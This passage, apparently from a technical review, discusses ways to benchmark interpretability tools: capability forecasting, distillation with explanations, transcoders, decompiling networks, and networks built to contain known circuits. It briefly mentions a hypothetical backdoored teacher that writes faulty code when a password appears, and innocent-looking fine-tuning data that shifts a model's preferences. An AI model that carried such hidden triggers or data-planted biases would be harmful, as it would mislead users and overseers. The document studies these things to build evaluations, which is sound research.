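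Howe also checked for false alarms by training 15 networks that could not learn induction, because they had only one layer or because their training text contained no repetition. None set off the alarm. In another artificial language, where knowing the previous token was useful even without induction, the alarm went off for all ten networks that couldn't learn induction. Howe solved this by requiring an early sign of copying in the network's outputs as well as the internal signal. The combined rule gave no false alarms and typically 1,900 steps' notice, so the best forecasting method here relied only partly on interpretability.

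The original rule, set in advance, gave correct forecasts in 19 of 20 cases on two new set-ups. Halving the learning rate then more than doubled the delay between the alarm and induction, so the predicted interval would have been wrong. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportion, predicting induction at about 1.19 times the training step at which the alarm occurred. The new rule passed a further blind test on five networks.

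Howe's study is the best evidence that an internal measure can forecast an ability earlier than a behavioural measure can. But it covers only one ability in tiny networks, and researchers already knew its precursor. They don't know the precursors of most abilities that worry developers.

### Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning

Other researchers forecast unwanted side effects of fine-tuning. These are tendencies, not capabilities, but the methods could apply to both. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, ran a set of training examples through a model and averaged the activations. They added this average to the model's activations on test questions to imitate fine-tuning without training the model. The examples looked innocent but could shift the model's preferences. The table gives the percentage of answers in which one model named each item as its favourite.

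| Item | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predictions were close for pandas and the United Kingdom, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. Their average error was 40.5 points, compared with 46 for predicting no change.

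Wang and colleagues report that their method beat a keyword search and a reading of the data by GPT-4o, neither of which detected anything. But they had already used keywords and language models to screen out suspicious examples, so these baselines were almost certain to fail. They also tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result, which nobody could do in a real forecast. The method took about 450 seconds, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for the fine-tuning itself, a saving of 20 to 35 minutes.

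Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a stronger rival method in *Alignment Forecasting*. They collected more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a certain model on certain data would increase a certain failing, such as flattery. In their best method, a language model reads the data and rates how strongly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple formula then combines the ratings with how often the failing usually appears and how prone the model already was to it. Given one case in which the failing increased and one in which it didn't, the method ranks them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 48% to 65% for language models asked directly for a forecast. Chen and colleagues could not compare their method with the activation method of Wang and colleagues, which needs internal access that the closed models in this test don't allow.

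*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses SAEs for something closer to a proper forecast. It grouped SAE features into clusters, used the clusters to form hypotheses about what a model would learn from its training data, and then trained a model to test those hypotheses. A benchmark would also need to record how often someone who only read the data would have made the same predictions.

### What a fair test would need

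A fair test of these tools would require many training runs, with whole training recipes held back for the final scoring. Some of the networks should be unable to learn the ability, and some of those should develop its usual precursor anyway, like the ones Howe's first rule got wrong. Each tool's users would submit its forecasts, with a range or a probability, before anyone continued the training.

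The baselines should include the loss curve, a ladder of small models, an item-response model and a short fine-tuning trial, all with the same computing budget as the tool. Researchers would then combine the baselines' predictions and measure how much adding the tool's output improves them. For abilities that appear during training, the score should cover the error in predicted timing, how far in advance the prediction was made and the false-alarm rate.

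The score from the standard recipe is only a lower bound on a model's ability. When a tool predicts a much higher score, researchers should try harder to bring out the ability, with better prompts and more training. They should make the same effort on a random sample of other models, because otherwise only the tool's high predictions would be retested. Researchers could estimate how often this extra effort succeeds by trying it on models with locked abilities.

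Such a test is practical for small networks. Howe completed hundreds of training runs on one consumer graphics card. The test would be much harder to run on the largest models, since a developer may train only one at a time and has nothing to compare it with, such as a version that was unable to learn the ability.

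## Distilling a model into a smaller one

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. If an interpretability tool has found what matters in the teacher, its output should help build a smaller or simpler model that behaves the same way. The ground truth is the teacher's outputs on held-out inputs, so nobody has to label an explanation as right or wrong.

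The main objection is that distillation works without any understanding. Developers routinely train students on a teacher's outputs alone, and the students are usually no easier to interpret than the teachers. Lillicrap and Kording note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that researchers had compressed ImageNet classifiers to about 100,000 parameters, but people still could not understand them. A tool should therefore be judged by how much the student improves when it also receives the tool's output, because a student can perform well without it.

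### Students that learn with explanations

*Evaluating Explanations*, a 2020 paper by Pruthi and colleagues, measures how much explanations help a student model imitate its teacher. The student's score is the share of unseen inputs on which it gives the same answer as the teacher. The value of a set of explanations is how much they raise this score.

The student receives explanations only during training, so they can't give away the teacher's answers during the test. For example, an "explanation" of a film review's rating could highlight the opening words if the teacher's verdict is positive and the next few words if it is negative. A student that saw these highlights during the test could tell the verdict from their position and get a perfect score.

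The teacher in the main experiment was BERT, an early language model, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each of seven attribution methods highlighted the 10% of tokens it scored as most important. During training, either a penalty pushed the students' attention towards the highlighted tokens, or the students had to predict the highlights as a second task. The table gives the percentage agreement with the teacher for BERT students trained with the attention penalty.

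| Highlighted tokens | 1,000 training reviews | 2,000 training reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| Random | 90.6 | 92.4 |
| A code for the verdict | 82.8 | 88.3 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 |
| The teacher's attention | 93.9 | 95.2 |

The teacher's attention may have done best because it suits an attention penalty. Pruthi and colleagues tested this with an older kind of network that has no attention and learned by predicting the highlights. With 4,000 reviews, highlights from the teacher's attention raised the student's agreement with the teacher from 71.1% to 78.1%. But random highlights raised it to 75.8%, and the code for the verdict raised it to 77.4%. Most of the improvement apparently came from having a second task of any kind. If they had compared only with the unaided student, they would have credited that improvement to the explanations.

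The gains also shrank as the training data grew. On a question-answering task, explanations added 7.9 points with 250 examples, 2.9 points with 4,000 and nothing with 16,000. The explanations reduced the number of examples the student needed, but examples are easy to collect when this only requires running the teacher.

### Improving a simple model

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *TIP*, made this kind of improvement the definition of interpretability. They start with a simple "target model", such as a linear formula, whose error is e. A procedure passes it information, usually from a more complex model, and its error becomes e′. The procedure is δ-interpretable if

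e′ ≤ δe.

If the error falls from 20% to 15%, for example, δ is 15/20, or 0.75. Lower values are better. The target model has to stay in its class, so the weights of a linear formula can change, but it can't gain interactions between features. The target can be a person, and *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017) explains that it need not be interpretable, since it serves only as a benchmark.

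One experiment used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to improve a linear formula for predicting how pleasant a smell is. The improved formula nearly matched the forest, and its five most important features prompted experts to do further laboratory work. People can read a formula like this, which is an advantage over ordinary distillation.

However, the definition doesn't require the information to be about the complex model. The error is measured on the task, so a procedure could score well by supplying facts about smells that the forest never learned. The method that Dhurandhar and colleagues used weights training examples by the complex model's confidence in them, so it needs only that model's outputs. A low δ shows that the procedure helped the target perform the task, but not that it revealed how the complex model works.

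### Passing on a circuit

A tool that returns a circuit gives the student something more specific to copy. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter one as a student. In one task, the model reads a description of which objects are in which boxes and has to name the contents of one box. In the other, it has to work out where a character believes an object is.

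The researchers started from attention heads known to matter for each task. They switched off each head in turn, recorded the effect on accuracy, and paired each student head with the teacher head whose removal had the most similar effect. They then trained the student to minimise

task loss + λ × the sum of (1 − CKA) over all pairs,

where the task loss measures errors in reproducing the teacher's answers and λ sets the weight of the second term. CKA, or centred kernel alignment, is 1 when two heads treat the same inputs as similar to each other and 0 when their patterns of similarity are unrelated. It can compare heads of different sizes. The table shows the student's accuracy when training changed only its circuit heads.

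| Training | Boxes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Answers, with whole layers aligned | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Answers, with matched heads aligned | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Answers, with randomly paired heads aligned | 0.63 | 0.49 |

On the box task, matched heads beat training on the teacher's answers alone by 0.05. This is a fairer estimate of the circuit's value than their 0.19 lead over random pairs, because the random pairs made the student worse than it was before training. Some of the 0.05 came from aligning internal activations in general, since aligning whole layers gained 0.02 without matching heads.

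Wadhwa and colleagues also checked whether the student had acquired the mechanism. In a student with 1 billion parameters, they measured how strongly each circuit head affected the answer. Their method raised the rank correlation between these effects and those of the paired teacher heads from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after training on answers alone. This correlation is better evidence of a shared mechanism than accuracy is. However, the method requires a known circuit and a student that can already do the task to some extent.

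### A comparison of four students

These experiments suggest a general test that answers the main objection. Researchers train four students of the same size, on the same inputs and with the same computing budget:

- The first learns from the correct labels, without the teacher.
- The second learns from the teacher's outputs.
- The third learns from the teacher's outputs and the tool's explanations.
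- The fourth learns from the teacher's outputs and scrambled explanations.

The score is agreement with the teacher on reserved inputs. The numbers below are invented to show three possible results, in percent.

| Student receives | Informative explanation | Helpful extra task | Harmful scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Teacher's outputs | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Outputs and explanations | 93 | 93 | 90 |
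| Outputs and scrambled explanations | 90.5 | 93 | 85 |

In all three cases, the rise from 84% to 90% comes from ordinary distillation and not from the tool. In the first case, informative explanations raise agreement by another three points, which removes 30% of the remaining disagreements. Scrambled explanations add only half a point, so about 2.5 points depend on what the explanations contain. In the second case, scrambling makes no difference, so the student must have benefited from the extra task, as the network without attention largely did in the film-review experiment. In the third case, the student does five points better with real explanations than with scrambled ones, but no better than with the teacher's outputs alone. A tool passes only if its student beats both the student trained on outputs alone and the student given scrambled explanations.

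The scrambling should break the link between each explanation and its input while preserving everything else. Researchers can do this by swapping explanations between inputs that got the same answer from the teacher, which preserves the explanations' length, format and any hint of the answer. For a circuit, they can pair the heads at random.

Equal computing budgets have to include the computation used to run the tool. If producing the explanations took as much computation as 10,000 extra teacher outputs, the student trained on outputs alone should get those 10,000 outputs. This could eliminate many of the gains from explanations, because the benefit disappeared with more data in the question-answering experiment.

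Researchers also need to repeat the training with different random seeds. Suppose each kind of student is trained five times and its scores typically vary by 0.8 points. The difference between two averages then has a standard error of

0.8 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.5 points,

so a 2.5-point lead would be convincing but a half-point lead would not.

Neither Pruthi and colleagues nor Wadhwa and colleagues included a student trained on correct labels. Without one, it is hard to tell how much a student has learned about the teacher and how much about the task.

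### Replacing parts by hand

Another answer to the objection is to set every weight in the student by hand instead of training it. To succeed, the person doing this must know an algorithm that works.

The best-known example is from InceptionV1, an image classifier with families of neurons that respond to curves, each neuron to a different orientation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read an algorithm from the weights, in which simpler detectors for lines and curves combine into better curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then used the algorithm's main ideas to build artificial curve neurons from scratch. On synthetic curves with a range of sizes and orientations, the handmade neurons responded much like the learned ones.

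This is strong evidence that the algorithm can detect curves, and fairly strong evidence that InceptionV1 uses something like it. But synthetic curves test only the behaviour the researchers had in mind. Olah and colleagues concede that their evidence doesn't rule out rare cases in which the neurons respond to something else. They also say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights, and a handmade version could omit these and still do nearly as well on a test of curves.

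A replacement can also copy a part accurately even when researchers have drawn the part's boundaries in the wrong place. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses SAEs to find curve detectors that fill gaps between the known orientations. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that dividing curves into many separate detectors is an artefact of SAEs, and represents all orientations with a single block of features. The handmade neurons could match the natural ones equally well whichever account is right.

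### Replacing parts with SAEs and transcoders

Handmade replacements take too much work for a whole language model, so researchers usually train the replacement. A transcoder is a network that imitates one feedforward layer of a model, using only a few active features at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trains it to minimise

‖layer output − transcoder output‖² + λ × (sum of feature activations).

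The first term rewards accurate imitation, and the second keeps most features inactive. An SAE is similar but reconstructs activations at a single point in the network. To test either one, researchers put it into the model in place of the original activations and measure how much worse the model predicts text. A common score is the share of the loss preserved,

(L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L),

where L is the original model's loss, Lᵣ the loss with the replacement, and L₀ the loss when zeros replace the layer's output. With invented losses of 3.2, 3.3 and 4.2, the score is 90%.

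Such a score can look better than it is, because setting a layer to zero does so much damage. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) instead compared the damaged model with earlier training checkpoints. Replacing one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with a transcoder raised its loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. Adding one SAE raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on about 10%.

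They then tested written explanations of the features with the kind of simulation Gao proposed, using Llama 3 8B to estimate the features' activations from the explanations. They adjusted the estimates to have a realistic spread and put them into the model. When they replaced all the features this way, the model did about as badly as it did with the layer set to zero.

False alarms were the main reason. The transcoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active at a time. If Llama 3 8B, which read the explanations, had correctly recognised inactive features 99% of the time, it would still have wrongly activated about 330, ten times the true number. Its actual rate was around 80%, which would mean roughly 6,500 false activations. Adjusting the estimates removed many of these but also removed correct ones. A stronger model might do better, but an explanation too vague to exclude similar features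 would mislead any model.

Even without written explanations, the choice of score can determine which replacement ranks higher. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active of a layer's original neurons and trained a linear map to correct the result. In Gemma 3 4B, this preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but it reconstructed the layer's output much less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct apparently has little effect on the model's behaviour.

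This comparison gives the neurons an advantage, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to preserve predictions, while transcoders normally learn only to imitate the layer. The main objection also applies here. The good score depended on a trained map that explains nothing, since the selected neurons performed poorly before the correction.

A transcoder is itself a student model, so its features may reflect its own structure rather than its teacher's. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that over half of the feature activations in late layers came from features that closely matched single neurons in the original model. The remaining features varied more between training runs. Repeating the training and checking which features recur would help to distinguish the original model's structure from the transcoder's.

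### Extracting a program

The simplest student is a short program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small transformers trained on tasks such as sorting numbers and copying text. They first translated each network into a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. This translation can produce an enormous program. They then removed every part that had little effect on the output and, where possible, replaced learned tables of numbers with simple operations such as "find the same token".

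Translating one network that finds the most frequent character in a text produced a program of 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduced to three. The short program counts how often each character appears and picks the one with the highest count. A network with a quarter as many layers gave an equivalent three-line program.

Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program's answer matched the network's, token for token, on at least 90% of inputs. They succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where the networks could handle inputs longer than those in training, and on none of the three where the networks couldn't. On formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, they succeeded with 9 of the 14 networks that could handle longer inputs and none of the other three.

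The researchers suggest that the method fails on networks that contain no simple program. This is plausible, but the method can also fail when a simple program exists, for instance if the network depends on a step that the translation has to simplify. A failed extraction therefore can't serve as ground truth that a network contains no simple program. The researchers also doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

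### Agreement on common inputs

A 90% threshold allows the student and teacher to disagree on one input in ten, and even a perfect score shows agreement only on the inputs tested. If they agree on all n independent test inputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on their true rate of disagreement is about 3/n, or three per thousand inputs when n is 1,000.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to write the weights of small networks that play the computer game Breakout. Both models then translated Astra's network into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Even if the positions were independent, that alone would only limit disagreements to about one in 16,000. But two other findings suggest closer agreement.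 The network's deciding neurons always switch fully on or off, and the programs also matched the network on boards that can't occur in the game.

The network written by Opus 5.5 uses smaller weights, so its neurons can end up partly on. Its translation was exact for positions that can occur in a game but not for impossible ones. This hardly matters for Breakout, but users of a language model may look for the strange inputs that the test left out.

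If a teacher writes faulty code whenever a prompt contains a certain password, a student trained on ordinary prompts could match it perfectly on those prompts without learning this behaviour, and an explanation that omitted the password would score no lower. Researchers should therefore search for inputs on which the student and teacher disagree, and report agreement on unusual inputs separately. In the four-student comparison, they could also score students on the inputs that the student given only outputs gets wrong, provided they choose these inputs with one set of students and test on another.

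### Networks with no short description

A tool may also fail this kind of test because the network can't be simplified. Lillicrap and Kording point out that three rules are enough to never lose at noughts and crosses, even though it has 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go perfectly, and any small set leaves out a lot that would improve play. They argue that networks trained on complicated parts of the world are more like Go. Recognising a balloon, for example, depends on many facts about balloons that don't follow from any general principle.

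If a language model has memorised a random string of characters from its training data, no description of how it recites the string can be much shorter than the string itself. A correct explanation would therefore not help to build a smaller student.

Some evidence supports the opposite view. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that when a network moves from memorising its training data to solving new cases, its internal complexity usually falls. The three-line programs also show that a large network can contain a very small algorithm. But most of this evidence comes from tasks with simple solutions.

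Goworek and colleagues tried a task that probably has none. They asked Astra to write the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network got about 50% of digits right, compared with 82% for a method that compares each image with the average image of each digit, and 97% for a trained network of the same design. This is only weak support for Lillicrap and Kording, because Astra had no images to learn from and wasn't describing an existing network. It may have failed because such weights are hard to write from memory.

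A benchmark can account for networks that resist simplification by testing students of several sizes. If ordinary students match the teacher well down to a million parameters and badly below that, a tool that produces a good student with 10,000 parameters has found something that ordinary training missed. Matching the teacher equally well with fewer parameters is a sign of understanding, as a shorter proof is. If every small student does badly, with or without explanations, the cause may be the network rather than the tool. Researchers could tell which only on networks that they already know to contain a short algorithm.

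## Building networks that contain a known algorithm

A researcher who builds an algorithm into a network knows what an interpretability tool should find there. The hard part is making the network follow only that algorithm while keeping it similar enough to ordinary networks that the test results are relevant to them.

### Known features in the data

It is simpler to control the data and train the network in the usual way. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generated small greyscale images that contain T-shaped or L-shaped patterns on a noisy background. In the simplest task, a classifier has to tell the two shapes apart, so an attribution method should highlight the pixels where the shapes appear. One of the scores is

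importance given to the shapes' pixels / total importance.

Clark and colleagues compared sixteen attribution methods with four baselines that ignore the classifier, including random scores and two edge detectors. Popular methods often did not beat these baselines by a statistically significant margin.

However, the location of the shapes is ground truth about the data, and the classifier may use only part of that information. In the simplest task, the T always appears near the top left and the L near the bottom right. A classifier can solve this task by checking only for a T at the top left, but the answer key includes both places. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and the score above doesn't penalise an explanation for leaving out some of the correct pixels.

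The classifier may also use pixels that are missing from the answer key. Suppose pixel P contains part of a shape plus noise, and pixel Q contains only the same noise. Subtracting Q from P removes the noise, so a good classifier may well do this. Q on its own has no statistical relationship with the right answer, and the benchmark counts any importance given to Q as a mistake. This scoring rule makes sense for someone who wants to learn about the data, but it penalises a tool for correctly describing a classifier that uses Q.

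*FunnyBirds* (2023) makes it easier to test which parts of an image a classifier uses. It consists of 50,500 artificial images of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Removing a part never turns a bird into another species, so researchers can remove the beak and measure how much the classifier's output changes. This shows whether the classifier depends on the beak, but not how it combines the beak with the other parts.

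### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) avoids this uncertainty by compiling a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The programs are written in RASP. Huang and colleagues did the reverse, translating trained networks into RASP.

One example program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the text "xacx", the answers at the four positions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't, then averages the marks up to each position. The compiler works in six steps:

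1. It draws a graph of the program's operations and their dependencies.
2. It works out which values each variable can take.
3. It translates each operation separately. An operation on single tokens becomes part of a feedforward layer, and an operation that moves information between positions becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each part comes after the ones it depends on.
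5. It joins the parts together. Each variable gets its own place in the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer.
6. It writes out the weights.

In the compiled network, this list has 14 numbers for each token. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. When researchers use a tool to find the fraction, they can check whether it identifies the right number.

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. *InterpBench* points out that most of their weights and activations are zero. They also lack superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap.

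Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training them to compress the list. The example program worked about as well with six numbers as with 14. A compressed sorting network was also almost always right, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of outputs was about 0.8, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The network seemed to have changed how it stored each item's target position, from a row of on-off switches to a single number. Although the training could adjust only one matrix, it made the answer key inexact. Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a tool, not a full validation.

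### Training a network to follow an algorithm

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains an ordinary network to follow a chosen algorithm. It assigns each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network and then uses interchange interventions, which run the network on one input but replace a part's activations with those from another input.

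For example, an algorithm might add three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. For 1, 2 and 3, the subtotal is 3 and the answer is 6. For 4, 5 and 7, the subtotal is 9. If we run the algorithm on 1, 2 and 3 but replace the subtotal with 9, the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12. A network that follows this algorithm should also output 12 when we run it on 1, 2 and 3 but swap in the activations that represent the subtotal for 4, 5 and 7. If those activations represented the sum of the last two numbers instead, the network would output 1 + (5 + 7) = 13.

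Interchange intervention training penalises the network whenever its output after a swap differs from the algorithm's output after the same swap. If this penalty is zero for every pair of inputs, the network responds to these swaps exactly as the algorithm does.

A network can give every right answer without passing this test. Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs are true. It has two internal components, each of which should represent one input. With 1 for true and 0 for false, they are

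h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and the network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It is right for all four possible inputs. But if we take h₁ from the input (1, 0) and h₂ from the input (0, 1), the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. Both components now represent "true", and the network outputs "false". There are 32 possible swaps (16 pairs of inputs for each component), and the network disagrees with the algorithm on six of them, so its interchange accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%. A single training step raised it to 100%.

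### Keeping the rest of the network out of the algorithm

Interchange intervention training never swaps the parts of the network that have no role in the algorithm, so it can miss computation in those parts. Suppose the algorithm calculates 3x + 2, and one spare part of the network adds x to the output while another subtracts it. The two cancel out even when researchers swap the part that calculates 3x + 2, so the training doesn't penalise them. A tool that correctly reported these spare parts would be scored as wrong, because the answer key doesn't include them.

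*InterpBench* introduces a strict version of the training, which combines three losses:

- The behaviour loss compares the network's normal output with the right answer. Without it, a network could learn to respond correctly to swaps but do the ordinary task badly.
- The interchange loss compares the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the same swap. It prevents the network from getting the right answers by a different method.
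- The strictness loss swaps a spare part and penalises the network if it no longer gives the right answer. It prevents the network from doing some of the work outside the planned circuit.

The strict version has loopholes too. A spare part can still add a constant to the output, since swapping it changes nothing. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suspected that spare parts could also act as backups. If the training swaps only one part at a time, two spare attention heads could copy the work of the head in the circuit, and a later layer could ignore whichever head disagreed with the other two. They therefore swapped random sets of spare parts, including each part with 50% probability, so the training swaps both spare heads in this example a quarter of the time.

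### A collection of networks with known circuits

*InterpBench* contains 86 small transformers trained in this strict way. In 85 of them, the algorithm is a compiled program, and in the other it is a simplified version of a published circuit that completes sentences with the right person's name. The main experiments used 16 of the networks, and training continued until each one passed every swap test on its validation data.

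The researchers then checked whether the spare parts had any effect. Swapping them had little effect in the strictly trained networks, but sometimes had a large effect in networks trained without the strictness loss. Replacing the spare parts' activations with averages also had no effect, but replacing them with zeros did. This may be because the circuits are not entirely correct, or because setting activations to zero is an unreliable test, as many researchers already believe.

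The researchers checked realism by training ordinary networks on the same tasks. In the example they show, the weights of the strictly trained network had a very similar distribution to those of the ordinary network, while most of the compiled network's weights were zero. They also ran the circuit-discovery method ACDC on all three kinds of network, removed the parts outside the circuits it found, and measured the remaining accuracy. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the strictly trained networks behaved more like the ordinary ones than the compiled networks did. These checks suggest that the strictly trained networks are realistic in their weights and in how they respond to one tool, but an ordinary network might still have learned a completely different algorithm.

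### Scoring a circuit

Once researchers know the true circuit, they can score a tool by counting how many of its connections the tool finds. Suppose the circuit has 20 connections, and a tool returns 25, of which 15 are right. The tool's precision, the share of the connections it returned that are right, is 15/25 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of the true connections it found, is 15/20 = 0.75.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If the network has 500 possible connections, the tool classifies 485 of them correctly, or 97%, but a tool that returned nothing would get 96%. Precision and recall show that such a tool finds nothing, and they also show how much better the first tool is than guessing. Picking 25 connections at random would find only one true connection on average, for a precision of 0.04.

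Precision and recall depend on how many connections a tool returns, which its user can usually adjust. *InterpBench* therefore tries a range of settings and summarizes the results as the area under the ROC curve. This area is the probability that the tool ranks a random true connection above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1.

The researchers compared five methods:

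- ACDC removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output noticeably.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these removals at once.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) improves the estimate by averaging several gradients.
- Subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off while the network still does the task.
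- Edgewise subnetwork probing does the same with connections.

ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, showed no clear difference between the two. ACDC also beat edgewise subnetwork probing and ordinary EAP, which performed poorly. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not statistically significant. *InterpBench* concludes that they are equally good on these tasks, but 16 networks are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

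The training method may have influenced this ranking. The researchers found very small gradients in the networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. This would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage that they might not have on ordinary networks. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the early public version, which had 17 networks, and found that some tasks didn't work as intended and others required only memorisation. They named five as the most robust.

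### Known or realistic

Researchers who train a network in a realistic way don't know whether it has learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the training or the algorithm itself may be unrealistic. The compressed sorting network shows how easily a network can depart from the intended algorithm when training has some freedom. A higher score on a benchmark with planted algorithms is therefore weaker evidence of progress than a higher score on a test of a model's abilities.

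The argument for planting algorithms anyway is that it replaces many doubts about a tool with one doubt about the test network, which researchers can reduce by making the network more realistic. *InterpBench* also argues, as *Pando* does, that a tool that fails in a simple setting is unlikely to succeed on larger models. But the small gradients suggest that a tool could fail on these networks for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere.

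Open Philanthropy asked for new benchmarks with realistic internal structure and realistic algorithms. *InterpBench* gives each step of an algorithm its own component, so it doesn't reward tools that can separate several computations within one component. For more realistic structure, Open Philanthropy recommended restricting the network as little as possible and leaving much of the structure to training. Nobody knows which algorithms ordinary networks use, but these networks certainly do more than one thing, so building networks that follow many algorithms at once would be a natural next step.

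Anders and Garriga-Alonso took this step on a small scale. They trained networks to do several simple tasks, with a token at the start of each input indicating which task to do. One task was to decide whether the parentheses in a string balance. Random strings almost never balance, so a network could be right about 99% of the time by always answering "no". The researchers had to construct training data that ruled this out.

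The circuits for the different tasks ran through the same feedforward layer. Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped that single neurons would respond to several unrelated things, as they do in ordinary networks. They ran out of time to check this or to test SAEs on the networks. They also pointed out that if an SAE didn't find the expected features, the SAE might be bad, or the training might not have produced those features.

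### Known features for sparse autoencoders

One way to avoid this ambiguity is to leave out the network and generate the activations directly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, build each list of activations from known features:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ + b,

where each d is a direction that represents one feature, each c is that feature's strength, and b is a constant. There are 16,384 features but only 768 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. About 34 features are active at a time. Some tend to occur together, and many belong to hierarchies, much as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog.

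The SAE receives only the activations. The researchers then match each SAE feature to the most similar true feature and check whether the two are active at the same times. The best type of SAE had an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes, which had a big advantage because they were trained on the right answers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also limited the SAEs to 4,096 features, because language models probably have more features than any SAE can represent.

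The benchmark also shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick features one after another, reconstructed the activations best but were poor at recovering the true features. As the true features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features less well.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more extreme case, with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions. Three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test, so the task was possible. These results support the Google DeepMind team's doubts about using reconstruction error to measure progress.

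Both tests assume that every feature is a direction and that activations are sums of features, which is the structure SAEs are designed to find. An SAE should therefore at least pass both tests, but one that does may still fail on language models if those models represent some features differently.

### Using known answers to test other scores

Researchers have to rely on substitute scores for ordinary networks, but they can check those scores using networks or data with known answers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) adapted several popular SAE scores to the artificial activations and tested them on 35 trained SAEs and a perfect one made from the true features.

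One of these scores, spurious correlation removal, uses a biased classifier, like the one that learned to detect gender instead of profession. It measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the SAE features most associated with gender. Under the standard settings, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The score's rank correlation with one measure of true quality was 0.65 when researchers switched off ten features. When they switched off 500, it was −0.64, meaning that better SAEs tended to get worse scores.

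Sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier works with only a few SAE features, was more reliable. Its correlations with the same measure ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks that involved features the SAEs had room for. However, correlations can depend on the design of the artificial data. In other versions of the data, the correlation for spurious correlation removal under standard settings ranged from −0.10 to 0.90.

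Circuits have a similar problem. Researchers usually judge a circuit by replacing the signals from outside it and measuring how closely the output still matches the full model's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the better of two circuits of equal size gets the higher score on this measure, called faithfulness. The study used ten networks from *InterpBench* and four tasks for which other researchers had published circuits in pretrained language models.

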